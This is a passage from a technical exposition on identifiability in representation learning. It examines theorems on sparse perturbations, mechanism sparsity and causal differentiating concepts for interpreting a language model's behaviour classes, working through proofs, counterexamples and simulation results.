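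The proof starts from the affine map ẑ = Az + c and requires the encoder to represent all pushes on one ball with the same two coordinates. Every other coordinate, which gives some weights a and b to the ball's two positions, must then stay unchanged under a push (δ₁, δ₂), so aδ₁ + bδ₂ = 0. If the pushes include (1, 1) and (1, −1), then a + b = 0 and a − b = 0, so both weights are zero. If every push on the ball is a multiple of (1, 1), the weights a = 1 and b = −1 also satisfy the equation, and a coordinate meant for another ball can depend on this ball's position. A block of p factors therefore needs changes in p linearly independent directions.

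The learner needs to be given information about which pushes act on the same ball, but not about which ball it is. Without this information, it could try every grouping with the held-out test from the previous section, but the search would be far too slow when there are many factors.

The method also requires choosing k. Setting k too high loses detail, because if factors change one at a time but the learner assumes blocks of two, it recovers only blocks of two. Setting k too low can be worse. A learner restricted to one-sparse changes can fit two-sparse data perfectly with the wrong factors, as the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) showed earlier.

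### Overlapping blocks

Overlaps between blocks can separate factors that never change alone. Suppose some pushes move one ball both horizontally and vertically, while others move two balls together, either both horizontally or both vertically. Let h₁ and v₁ be the positions of the first ball and h₂ the horizontal position of the second. The result for separate blocks applies to each set of pushes, so the coordinate that matches h₁ must satisfy two equations:

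ẑ = a₁h₁ + a₂v₁ + a₃ and ẑ = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + b₃.

Subtracting one from the other gives

(a₁ − b₁)h₁ + a₂v₁ − b₂h₂ + (a₃ − b₃) = 0.

This can hold for all positions only if a₂ and b₂ are zero, so ẑ depends on h₁ alone.

In general, a coordinate that belongs to two blocks can contain only the factors that both blocks share. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with four factors and the blocks {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. The argument above applies because {1,2} and {3,4} cover all four factors without overlapping, as do {2,3} and {4,1}. Each factor is the only one shared by some pair of blocks. For example, factor 2 is the only one in both {1,2} and {2,3}. The encoder therefore recovers all four factors separately.

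Blocks with larger overlaps separate the factors less completely. With six factors and the blocks {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {2,3,4} and {5,6,1}, factors 1 and 4 are recovered individually, but 2 stays mixed with 3, and 5 with 6.

Changing factors in blocks requires more distinct perturbations than changing them one at a time. If d factors are arranged in a circle and the blocks are all the runs of p neighbouring factors, the theorem requires p × d perturbations, and p must divide d. In the four-factor example, this means 8 perturbations, compared with 4 if each factor changed alone.

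### Pairs that share some factors

Ahuja and colleagues need to know which pairs underwent the same shift. Locatello, Poole and colleagues avoid this in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). They assume that the two cases in a pair share a random subset S of the factors, which the learner does not know. Their coverage condition concerns two independently drawn subsets, S and S′. For every factor i, there must be some chance that i is the only factor in both:

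P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0.

This condition does not require changes to be sparse. Suppose there are three factors and each pair shares exactly one of them, chosen uniformly at random. Two factors change in every pair, but the condition holds, because the chance that two pairs both share only a given factor is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Now suppose each pair shares either {1,2} or {3}, with equal probability. Only 1.5 factors change on average, but the condition fails, because factors 1 and 2 always change or stay the same together.

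The method also assumes that the factors are independent, whereas Ahuja and colleagues allow any continuous distribution. Independence is doubtful in the income example, since some occupations employ far more men than women.

### Actions and past states

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) lets every factor change at every moment but assumes that each has few direct influences, which brings the work close to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

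In their example, someone steers a robot by remote control past a tree and a ball. The learner sees the commands and pictures of the scene, and the factors are the positions of the three objects. A command affects only the robot. The robot's next position also depends on its current position and on the tree, which may block it. The ball's next position depends on the current positions of all three objects, and the tree doesn't move. These influences form a graph, with edges from each command and each current position to the next positions it affects.

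Among models that fit the data equally well, the learner chooses the one whose learned graph has the fewest edges. Mixing concepts within coordinates tends to add edges. If two learned coordinates both mix the positions of the robot and the tree, a command affects both coordinates, so the graph needs two edges, whereas one would be enough if each position had its own coordinate.

This approach assumes that factors influence one another only from one moment to the next, which is reasonable if the pictures follow one another quickly. Each picture must also determine all the factors. If the ball can be hidden behind either the tree or the robot, we can't tell where it is from a single picture, and the theorem does not apply.

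The theorem has a coverage condition called the graphical criterion. Write Pa(i) for the set of factors that influence factor i at the next step, Ch(j) for the factors that factor j influences, and Ch(a) for the factors that action a affects. For every factor p, there must be a choice of these sets that has only p in common:

(⋂ Pa(i)) ∩ (⋂ Ch(j)) ∩ (⋂ Ch(a)) = {p}.

The choice can include any number of sets of each kind, or none.

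Three actions that affect factors {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} meet the criterion even if past states have no influence, because {1,2} and {1,3} share only factor 1, {1,2} and {2,3} share only factor 2, and {1,3} and {2,3} share only factor 3.

The robot scene meets this condition even without commands. The tree is influenced only by itself, and the ball influences nothing else. The robot influences itself and the ball, and is influenced by itself and the tree, so the robot is the only factor in both sets. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a graph always meets the condition if every factor influences its own next value and no two factors influence each other.

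### Which factors stay mixed

Many graphs fail the criterion. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the earlier work, shows which factors may then stay mixed. It also drops the earlier restriction to certain families of distributions.

When the sparsity comes from actions, learned coordinate i may contain factor j only if every action that affects factor i also affects factor j. For example, suppose the only actions are A, which affects factors 1 and 2, and B, which affects factors 1 and 3.

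| Coordinate | Actions on the matching factor | Other factors it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | None |
| 2 | A | Factor 1 |
| 3 | B | Factor 1 |

Coordinate 1 contains only factor 1 because no other factor responds to both actions. Coordinate 2 may contain factor 1, but not factor 3, which does not respond to A. The rule also means that a researcher who cares about only one factor can isolate it with an action that affects that factor alone. For example, if a person controls only the robot's motor, one coordinate will follow the robot alone, though the others may mix all three positions.

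For influences from past states, coordinate i may contain factor j only if everything that influences i also influences j, and j also influences everything that i influences. Suppose the robot starts to chase the ball, so that each influences the other. They now have the same influences and the same effects, so they may stay mixed, but the tree is still recovered separately.

The MCC is too strict for such cases because it penalises mixing that the theory allows. Lachapelle and colleagues propose a score based on predicting each true factor from only the learned coordinates that the rule permits. Their score always lies between the MCC and R, the correlation achieved by predicting from all the coordinates.

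### Why variety matters more than fewness

Let z₁ be the position of a cup and z₂ the position of the tray it stands on. Sometimes a person moves only the cup. At other times the person moves the tray, which always moves the cup too, and the cup slides a small, varying distance across the tray.

For pairs of observations, sparsity requires that a change in the cup alone should change only one coordinate. So the first column of A has a single non-zero entry, and up to reordering,

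ẑ₁ = az₁ + bz₂ and ẑ₂ = cz₂.

The second coordinate follows the tray alone, but b is undetermined because moving the tray almost always changes both coordinates, whatever b is. For example, the first coordinate could be the cup's position plus five times the tray's. More data of the same kind would not help, but cases in which the tray moves while the cup stays in place would force b to be zero.

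Here the factor that never changes by itself gets the clean coordinate. The rule for actions gives the reverse, so which coordinate to trust depends on the kind of data. If one action affects the cup and another affects both the cup and the tray, the cup's coordinate is clean, but the tray's may also depend on the cup. The rules differ because a shift δ becomes Aδ in the learned coordinates, while the proof for actions uses changes in the gradient of the log-probability, which transform by the inverse transpose of A.

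Now suppose the cup never slides, so when the tray moves, the cup moves exactly as far. All changes are multiples of (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the two kinds are equally common. We can compare the true factors with the coordinates v₁ = z₁ − z₂ and v₂ = z₂.

| Change | In z₁ and z₂ | Coordinates changed | In v₁ and v₂ | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
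| Tray and cup | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | | 1 |

A learner that minimises the average number of changed coordinates will choose v₁ and v₂. The coordinate v₁, the position of the cup relative to the tray, is a sensible quantity that a person might recognise, but it is not the factor that generated the data.

With two factors, a change counts as 1 if it lies along an axis and as 2 otherwise, so the average is 2 minus the share of changes that lie along the axes. Minimising this average selects the two most common directions of change as the axes. Seeing each factor change alone is therefore not always enough to recover the true factors. Suppose the cup moves alone in 30% of cases, the tray moves alone in 20%, and the two move together by equal amounts in 50%. The true factors give an average of 1.5, but v₁ and v₂ give 1.2.

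If the cup slides by varying amounts in that last 50%, the true factors still give an average of 1.5. But the joint changes now point in many different directions, each of them rare, and replacing the tray's axis with any one of them gives an average of nearly 1.7. The true factors now give the lower average, although the changes are no sparser than before.

Actions need the same variety. In the extended version, Lachapelle and colleagues consider an intervention that affects two factors and is either on or off. If past states play no role, it produces only one difference, which cannot span a two-dimensional block. This can be fixed by using several interventions known to affect the same factors, or an intervention whose effect varies with past states. An action of adjustable strength a can also work. If it raises the averages of two factors by a and a², a small increase in a moves them in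 the direction (1, 0) when a = 0 and (1, 2) when a = 1. If both effects are linear in a, the direction never changes and the condition fails.

Linear dynamics can even make the wrong graph sparser than the right one. Lachapelle and colleagues give a general construction, of which this is a small case:

next z₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + noise, next z₂ = 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise.

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Each factor influences both, so the graph has four edges. After the 45-degree rotation from the first section, the equations become

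next u₁ = 0.8u₁ + noise, next u₂ = 0.2u₂ + noise.

The noise is still independent, and the graph has only two edges. A learner that minimizes the number of edges will select the rotated coordinates, which are as thoroughly mixed as possible.

### Simulations with known shifts

Ahuja and colleagues ran simulations with single factors and with pairs of factors. They trained each encoder on 10,000 cases in which a neural network had mixed the factors. The uniformly distributed factors were independent, while each normally distributed factor could depend on others in its half of the list. For single factors and separate pairs, they applied either all the perturbations or one chosen at random to each case.

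| Factors | Single, all perturbations | Single, one per case | Separate pairs, all perturbations | Separate pairs, one per case | Overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 normal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 normal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 20 normal | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 6 uniform | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 10 uniform | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
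| 20 uniform | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The scores for single factors and overlapping pairs are MCCs. For separate pairs, the score is the average R² between true and learned pairs, which does not measure mixing within a pair.

The theorems assume that every case, or at least every small neighbourhood of similar cases, undergoes all the perturbations. When each case undergoes only one perturbation, this assumption becomes less realistic as the number of factors grows, because 10,000 cases spread over 20 dimensions have few close neighbours. This probably explains much of the fall in the scores. Overlapping pairs worked fairly well, as the theory predicts. Their higher scores for normal factors may partly reflect correlations between the factors, which can inflate the MCC.

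The tests on images of balls, which used one perturbation per image, also included moves of two positions at a time.

| Perturbations | Two balls | Three balls | Four balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position at a time | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| Two positions at a time, as many perturbations as factors | 0.710 | 0.817 | 0.866 |
| Two positions at a time, as many perturbations as possible pairs | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.934 |

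The scores in the middle row should not be read as partial success. Ahuja and colleagues describe a trained encoder that mixed the balls' positions. When one ball moved by c, the encoder shifted that ball's predicted position by only about c/2, and shifted the predicted position of each of the other n − 1 balls by about c/(2(n − 1)) in the opposite direction. If the positions are independent and have equal variance, such an encoder still has an MCC of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 for two, three and four balls.

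These values match the middle row almost exactly, which suggests that training got stuck at this solution. If so, the encoders did not even separate the balls, and the score rises with the number of balls only because the unwanted shifts are spread more thinly. The team's calculation shows that, under simplifying assumptions, training can get stuck there even though the encoder does not satisfy the shift equation. The theorems cover only encoders that satisfy this equation, so a researcher could detect the failure from the remaining training error without knowing the true positions.

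### Simulations with sparse graphs

Lachapelle and colleagues tested data sets of a million examples each, in which a random neural network turned 10 factors into 20 observed numbers. In some data sets only past states influenced the factors, and in others only 10 actions did. They trained a model in which each possible edge could be switched on or off, and penalized every edge it kept.

In all four main data sets, which satisfied the assumptions, a penalty of the right strength raised the MCC and made the learned graph more accurate. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives with this penalty, but did only about as well as they did without it. Most of the alternatives had a high R² but a low MCC, so they recovered the factors only up to a linear mixing.

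The team also broke the assumptions on purpose.

| Violated assumption | How the data violated it | Effect of the penalty on the MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Varied influence of past states | Next state linear in the current one | No improvement |
| Varied influence of actions | Linear effects | Smaller improvement |
| Graphical criterion, past states | Two groups of five factors, with every factor influencing its whole group | Smaller improvement |
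| Graphical criterion, actions | Five pairs of factors, with the same two actions affecting both members of a pair | Smaller improvement |
| Fixed variance | Variance depends on past states or actions | Smaller improvement |

When only the graphical criterion fails, the penalty should still remove some of the mixing, because the later rule for partial separation allows mixing within each group or pair but not between them. The one case with no improvement had linear dynamics, which can make a wrong graph as sparse as the right one or sparser. In further tests with random graphs, the penalty helped except when each possible edge between different factors had a 75% chance of being present.

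Since the true factors are unknown in practice, the team trained the model several times at each penalty strength and chose the strength at which the runs agreed best. This usually worked, but in one data set with past states, very strong penalties produced runs that agreed closely with each other even though they matched the true factors poorly. The graphs in these runs had fewer than 10 edges for 10 factors, too few to meet the graphical criterion, so the team excluded such graphs before choosing the strength.

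## Stating the assumption for a language model's behaviour

The theorems so far rely on before-and-after pairs, known actions or an order in time. Someone studying how a language model judges incomes may have only unrelated biographies, the activations they produce and the model's answers. Goyal and colleagues group the biographies by the model's answers and assume that changing a single factor can turn some of these answers into others.

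Goyal and colleagues give the definitions and proofs in the version of *Causal Differentiating Concepts* they submitted to NeurIPS 2025. They make the same claim in the abstract published there, that the method recovers disentangled concepts under a sparsity assumption, but the proofs may have changed since the submission.

### Behaviour classes and a high-level model

A language model can word the same response in many ways, so Goyal and colleagues first sort its responses into m coarse behaviour classes. For example, "I am sorry..." and "I can not respond..." both count as refusals. An expert can define the classes, or an algorithm can cluster the inputs by the model's next-word probabilities. In the income example, clustering the inputs by the probability of "yes" gives the four classes described earlier: high, middle male, middle female and low.

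Goyal and colleagues then assume that a high-level model M explains the classes. M is a simplified description of the network, and it computes the class c from d factors z. The text x can affect the class only through these factors, which they write as c ⊥ x | z. If the only factors are gender and occupation, for example, two biographies of female accountants must have the same class probabilities, even if only one mentions a prestigious university. If the university affects the class, it must also be a factor.

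Some earlier methods also match activations to a high-level model, but a researcher has to write out that model in full beforehand. Goyal and colleagues only assume that a suitable model exists, and make two assumptions about its form. The first is that the log-probabilities of the classes are linear in the factors, apart from a normalising term that all classes share:

p(C = c | z) = exp(w_c · z) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · z).

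Each class has a weight vector, w_c, and the class with the highest score w_c · z is the most probable. With occupation coded as 1, 0 or −1 and gender as 1 for male and −1 for female, the following weights reproduce the income pattern.

| Class | Weight on occupation | Weight on gender |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0 |
| Middle, male | 0 | 5 |
| Middle, female | 0 | −5 |
| Low | −10 | 0 |

A male lawyer gets scores of 10, 5, −5 and −10, which gives the high class a probability of 99.3%. A male accountant gets 0, 5, −5 and 0, so the middle male class has a probability of 98.7%.

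Using four classes makes this assumption more flexible than it looks. If the log-odds of "yes" against "no" were linear in the factors, gender would shift them by the same amount in every occupation, but here gender matters only for middle incomes.

Goyal and colleagues motivate the assumption with the last layer of a language model, where the score of each possible next token is a linear function of the activation. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* makes a similar assumption about labels. But the assumption may not hold for behaviours even if it holds for tokens. Scores that are linear in the activation need not be linear in the factors. Also, when a class merges several responses, its probability is a sum of exponentials, and the logarithm of that sum is usually not linear even if each response fits the formula.

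### Replacing one factor at a time

Goyal and colleagues state the second assumption, which concerns sparse changes, using interchange interventions. An interchange intervention replaces one factor's value in one case with its value from another case. For example, replacing a female lawyer's occupation with a male painter's gives a female painter, and M's classification changes from the high class to the low class.

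Other researchers carry out interchange interventions on the network itself. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) copies an activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another. In one example, the model is given Chicago and produces Washington, D.C. by first computing the country and then its capital. If an activation encodes the country, copying it from a prompt about another country should shift the model's output towards that country's capital.

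Goyal and colleagues can't do this because they don't yet know where the network encodes each factor. They intervene only in the assumed model M, so the definition describes what would happen and involves no experiment.

This distinction matters for what the method can show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort causal questions into three levels:

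1. whether two things are associated
2. whether changing one changes the other
3. whether, for a particular input, a change would have led to a different result

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one, and that claims at the third level are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The interchange intervention belongs to the third level, but a set of biographies with the model's answers provides evidence at the first, so the method's causal content comes from its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues credit *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, which shares an author with their paper (Dhanya Sridhar), and other papers with developing assumptions sufficient to identify some concepts. They say that whether such assumptions hold when people use the methods is a practical question.

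Factor r is the causal differentiating concept between classes k and l if it meets two conditions:

- **Necessary:** for every input in class k and every input in class l, replacing any single factor other than r in the first input with its value from the second never moves the first input to class l.
- **Sufficient:** for at least one input in class k and one in class l, replacing factor r in this way does move the first input to class l.

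"Necessary" and "sufficient" have weaker meanings here than usual. Factor r can be necessary even if changing two other factors together would also produce class l, and sufficient even if replacing it works for only one pair of inputs. Still, two factors can't both be the causal differentiating concept for the same change of class, because if replacing the second factor ever worked, the first would not be necessary.

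The second assumption is that every factor is the causal differentiating concept between at least one pair of classes. Goyal and colleagues call this the assumption of 1-sparse causal differentiating concepts.

The weights sometimes show directly that a factor is necessary. If the weights of two classes differ only for factor r, changing any other factor adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot change which class scores higher. In the table of weights, the high and low classes differ only in their weight on occupation, and the two middle classes differ only in their weight on gender.

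### The income example, pair by pair

Four classes make six pairs. For each pair, the table shows what happens when an input in the first class receives one factor from an input in the second.

| First class → second class | Replacing occupation | Replacing gender | Causal differentiating concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| High → low | Always gives low | Stays high | Occupation |
| High → middle male | Gives middle male if the lawyer is male | Stays high | Occupation |
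| High → middle female | Gives middle female if the lawyer is female | Stays high | Occupation |
| Middle male → middle female | Stays middle male | Always gives middle female | Gender |
| Middle male → low | Always gives low | Stays in the middle | Occupation |
| Middle female → low | Always gives low | Stays in the middle | Occupation |

The reverse changes give the same answers. For example, changing a male painter's occupation to accountant moves him to the middle male class, while changing his gender leaves him in the low class. Occupation is the causal differentiating concept for five pairs and gender for one, so both factors are covered.

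A female lawyer can't move to the middle male class through a single replacement, because both her gender and her occupation would have to change. The definition allows this because a male lawyer can move there with one replacement, and it requires only that some inputs be one change away from the other class. It therefore doesn't imply that most differences between biographies are sparse.

Only one pair covers gender. If the model's answers for middle-income men and women were so similar that clustering put them in the same class, gender would no longer affect the class, and no pair would cover it. The choice of classes therefore partly determines which factors the method can find.

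### Why matching the probabilities gives an affine map

Theorem 1 of Goyal and colleagues uses only the first assumption. It concerns an encoder with d learned coordinates, ẑ, and a predictor with the same form as M but learned weights q_c. If the two together predict the classes as well as possible, then by the theorem ẑ equals the factors up to an affine transformation.

The proof begins with the fact that the prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Setting the two formulas equal and taking logarithms gives, for every class c,

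q_c · ẑ = w_c · z + b(x).

The term b(x) comes from the normalising sums. It is the same for all classes but can differ from one input to the next. The submitted proof stacks these equations for all classes and concludes that ẑ = Az + b′ if there are more classes than factors. Read literally, this treats b(x) as a constant. Subtracting the equation for one reference class, labelled 0, fixes the problem because b(x) cancels:

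(q_c − q₀) · ẑ = (w_c − w₀) · z.

Each side is now the log-odds of class c against class 0, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the income example, the log-odds of high against low are 20 × occupation, and the log-odds of middle male against middle female are 10 × gender. An encoder that reproduces all the probabilities must reproduce these two log-odds as weighted sums of its coordinates, so occupation and gender are both linear functions of the learned coordinates.

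For d factors, stacking d such differences gives Qẑ = Wz, where the rows of Q and W are the differences in the learned and the true weights, respectively. If both matrices are invertible, then ẑ = Q⁻¹Wz, so ẑ is a linear function of z. Adding a constant to each class's score would also allow an offset. It is enough to check that W is invertible. If it is, and the factors vary in all d directions, then Qẑ also varies in all d directions, so Q must be invertible too.

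*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves the general result by choosing one more label than there are dimensions, so that the weight differences are linearly independent. Having more classes than factors makes this independence possible but does not guarantee it. In a counterexample from *All or None* (2024), three classes have the weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first factor adds the same amount to every class's score, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Adding a cosine wave to the first coordinate therefore changes no prediction, but the new coordinates are no longer linearly related to the original ones.

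*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) calls the requirement for enough independent differences the diversity condition, and argues that it is mild for neural networks because randomly chosen starting weights almost never violate it. This argument is weaker for behaviour classes because a researcher may define only three or four of them, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. The classes' true weights also depend on how the behaviour works, so they may not be random.

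In a study of refusals, for instance, Goyal and colleagues divide prompts into three classes by whether the probability of refusal is high, medium or low, and fit two coordinates. Determining two coordinates requires at least three classes. But if the three classes only mark successive stages along one scale, their weights may lie on a line, and then the probabilities determine only one direction in the factor space.

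The proof also requires the predicted probabilities to match the true ones exactly. With the weights above, a male lawyer has a 0.7% chance of belonging to the middle male class and almost no chance of belonging to the middle female class, and these chances are reversed for a female lawyer. An encoder that ignored the gender of lawyers could assign about 0.3% to each class. Its predictions would be only slightly worse, but it would not be affine, because it would still separate male from female accountants. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) treats what near-equal predictions imply as a separate problem from exact identifiability.

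The two assumptions are also in tension. The definition of a causal differentiating concept treats the class as a fixed function of the factors, so every male lawyer is in the high class. If the training data contain only these fixed labels, the best possible predictor gives the correct class a probability approaching 1. An encoder that maps all lawyers to one point can then do as well as one that separates men from women. Theorem 1 works only if the labels vary at random with the probabilities in the formula, or if the predictor is trained on those probabilities. One way to reconcile the assumptions is to train on the probabilities and let M return the most probable class.

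### From an affine map to separate factors

An affine encoder can still mix occupation and gender. By Theorem 2, adding the second assumption removes the mixing, leaving only permutation and scaling undetermined. For a pair of classes, the learner guesses a one-sparse change, and training is used to find one case in each class whose learned coordinates differ by exactly this guess. Together, the guesses must span all d dimensions.

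The second assumption implies that for every factor r, some input in one class and some input in another differ only in r, and the proof starts from this corollary. If the learner picks exactly this pair of inputs for each factor, the column argument of Ahuja and colleagues shows that the factors are recovered up to permutation and scaling.

### Two real inputs that differ in one factor

The corollary does not follow from the definition, because an intervention in M can produce a combination of factors that no real text has. Suppose all the lawyers in the data are men and all the painters are women. In M, changing a lawyer's occupation gives a male painter, so occupation is still the causal differentiating concept between the high and low classes. But every lawyer in the data differs from every painter in both occupation and gender.

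Each factor still sometimes changes alone in these data. A male lawyer and a male accountant differ only in occupation, and a male accountant and a female accountant differ only in gender. But the learner does not know which pairs of classes contain such matches. We can compare the true factors with the coordinates v₁ = occupation − gender/2 and v₂ = gender/2.

| Biographies in the data | Occupation, gender | v₁, v₂ |
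|---|---|---|
| Male lawyers | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Male accountants | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Female accountants | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Female painters | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Three of the six pairs of groups differ in one coordinate when the coordinates are the true factors. Four do when the coordinates are v₁ and v₂, because the groups then form a square with its sides parallel to the axes. A learner trained to maximise the number of such pairs will therefore select v₁, which mixes the two factors. Adding female lawyers and male painters to the data would make all six pairs differ in one true factor.

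Joshi and colleagues note, for example, that we can't test whether sentiment and topic vary independently without observing cases in which one changes and the other does not. When factors are continuous, a finite set of texts is unlikely to contain two that match exactly on all but one factor, so in practice the learner has to accept approximate matches.

### When the learner picks the wrong pair

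Even when the right pairs exist, the learner may select others. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the data show which observations belong together. Here the learner is given only the classes, so it can pair whichever two cases fit its encoder.

An encoder could return occupation and a₂ = occupation − gender, one of the two mixed activations from the first section. It would map a male lawyer to (1, 0) and a female painter to (−1, 0). These two people differ in both occupation and gender, but their learned coordinates differ only in the first entry, so the pair satisfies the learner's condition for the high and low classes.

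Goyal and colleagues try to rule out such choices by contradiction. They suppose the learner has guessed coordinate s for a pair of classes but picked the wrong two inputs. They start with two inputs that differ only in factor r, then change another factor, u, in the second input by just enough to cancel the difference in coordinate s. If A_sr and A_su are the amounts by which coordinate s changes per unit of r and u, and b is the original difference in r, the required change in u is −b × A_sr / A_su. The two inputs now belong to different classes but have the same value of coordinate s. The proof treats this as a violation of the necessary condition.

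The necessary condition is an assumption about the true factors, but the proof applies it to the learner's guess. The training objective does not force the guess to satisfy this condition. It requires only that some pair of cases differ by the guessed amount, so other cases in the same two classes can still have equal values of coordinate s.

The proof also assumes that the altered input exists and stays in its class. Suppose coordinate s is occupation + 0.5 × gender. Replacing a lawyer's occupation with a painter's lowers s by 2, so gender would have to rise by 4 to cancel the change. But gender can only be −1 or 1, so it can rise by at most 2. For the encoder that returns occupation and a₂, the formula divides by zero, because the guessed coordinate for the high and low classes is occupation, which gender does not affect.

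### A direct proof for the income example

The income example can do without the contradiction if all six kinds of biography occur and the learner has to satisfy all six pairs of classes. Theorem 1 has already made the encoder affine. Members of the two middle classes differ only in gender, so gender must affect exactly one learned coordinate. Call this the second coordinate and write it as

ẑ₂ = p × occupation + q × gender + constant,

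where q is not zero. The first coordinate does not depend on gender, so it must depend on occupation, since otherwise A would not be invertible. In each of the other five pairs, occupation differs and the first coordinate changes. For each pair, the learner therefore has to find two people with the same value of ẑ₂.

| Classes | People compared | Equal values of ẑ₂ require |
|---|---|---|
| High and middle male | Male lawyer, male accountant | p = 0 |
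| High and middle male | Female lawyer, male accountant | p = 2q |
| High and middle female | Female lawyer, female accountant | p = 0 |
| High and middle female | Male lawyer, female accountant | p = −2q |

Each pair of classes allows two possibilities, and p = 0 is the only value that works for both pairs. So the second coordinate depends on gender alone, and the encoder has separated the factors. Requiring the condition to hold for every pair also rules out the mixed encoder with a₂, which satisfies it for only two of the six pairs (high with low, and the two middle classes with each other). If the condition had to hold for only one pair per factor, those two pairs would be enough for the mixed encoder to pass.

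### A counterexample with continuous factors

The argument depends on occupation and gender having few possible values. Suppose instead that occupation is a continuous score for how well paid the work sounds, and gender a continuous score for how male the biography reads. The weights stay the same, and each biography is assigned its most probable class. Ignoring ties, that class is high if 2 × occupation is greater than the absolute value of gender, and low if −2 × occupation is greater than the absolute value of gender. Otherwise, it is middle male if gender is positive and middle female if gender is negative.

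Both assumptions hold. The log-probabilities are linear up to the shared term, occupation is the causal differentiating concept between high and low, and gender is the causal differentiating concept between the two middle classes. But the encoder that returns occupation and a₂ now passes for every pair.

| Classes | First case (occupation, gender) | Second case (occupation, gender) | First case (occupation, a₂) | Second case (occupation, a₂) |
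|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| High and middle male | (1, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| High and middle female | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Middle male and middle female | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Middle male and low | (0, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Middle female and low | (0, −0.5) | (−1, −1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |

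In each row, only one of the encoder's coordinates changes, and the six changes span both dimensions. The encoder also predicts the class probabilities perfectly, because the factors are linear functions of its coordinates. But a₂ depends equally on occupation and gender, so the encoder has not recovered the factors up to permutation and scaling.

Imposing the necessary condition on the learned coordinates would not help either. Changing a₂ while holding the first coordinate fixed changes only gender, which never turns high into low. Changing the first coordinate while holding a₂ fixed moves occupation and gender by the same amount, which under these weights never turns middle male into middle female. So each learned coordinate is also a causal differentiating concept. Both descriptions satisfy the two assumptions, so the assumptions can't single out the original factors. Theorem 2 needs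 a further condition when factors are continuous.

One such condition would apply sparsity to the class weights. Suppose the researcher knows d pairs of classes whose true weights differ for only one factor, with a different factor for each pair, and requires the learned weights for the same pairs to differ in only one coordinate. The log-odds for each pair are then a multiple of one factor and also of one learned coordinate, apart from a possible constant, so that factor and that coordinate must match up to scaling. This would reject the mixed encoder, because the log-odds between the two middle classes are 10 × gender, which in the encoder's coordinates is 10 × occupation − 10 × a₂ and so depends on both coordinates.

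Under this condition, the researcher doesn't need real inputs that differ in only one factor, but does have to know which pairs of classes to use, because any d linearly independent weight differences are one-sparse in some coordinates, just as any d linearly independent changes are. For example, if the researcher chose the pairs (high, middle male) and (high, middle female), the learned coordinates would be multiples of 2 × occupation − gender and 2 × occupation + gender.

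## Fitting the encoder and scoring the factors

The assumptions don't always single out the true factors, so it matters which factors training produces in practice. Goyal and colleagues first tested their method where they knew the true factors, on artificial data and on biographies with simulated answers, and then on a language model's refusals, where they didn't.

### The training procedure

1. Sort the model's responses into behaviour classes.
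2. Attach an encoder to the language model's final layer. The encoder is a small neural network that turns each activation into d coordinates, where d is much smaller than the size of the activation.
3. Train the encoder together with a predictor, a single linear layer that computes the probability of each class from the coordinates.
4. For each pair of classes, guess a difference that has only one non-zero entry.
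5. Sample cases from the two classes, find the two whose coordinates differ by an amount closest to the guess, and adjust the encoder to bring them closer to it.
6. Require the guesses to span all d dimensions.

Step 3 aims for the affine map of Theorem 1, and steps 4 to 6 are meant to remove the remaining mixing. For classes k and l with guess δ̂, the quantity that step 5 reduces is

pair loss = minimum over sampled pairs of ‖ẑ(case in l) − ẑ(case in k) − δ̂‖².

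Suppose the guess for the difference between the high and low classes is (−2, 0), and the encoder places a lawyer at (1.1, 0.8). A painter at (−0.9, −0.7) differs from the lawyer by (−2.0, −1.5), which misses the guess by (0, −1.5) and gives a squared distance of 2.25. A painter at (−1.0, 0.9) misses it by only (−0.1, 0.1), which gives a squared distance of 0.02. Training uses only the second painter, so most lawyer-painter pairs can still differ in gender.

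The pair loss has no natural scale. Halving all coordinates and guesses while doubling the predictor's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the pair loss to a quarter. A small pair loss therefore means little unless we compare it with the spread of the coordinates.

### What the choices control

The proof needs more classes than coordinates. Finer classes may reveal more factors but leave fewer cases in each class to sample from.

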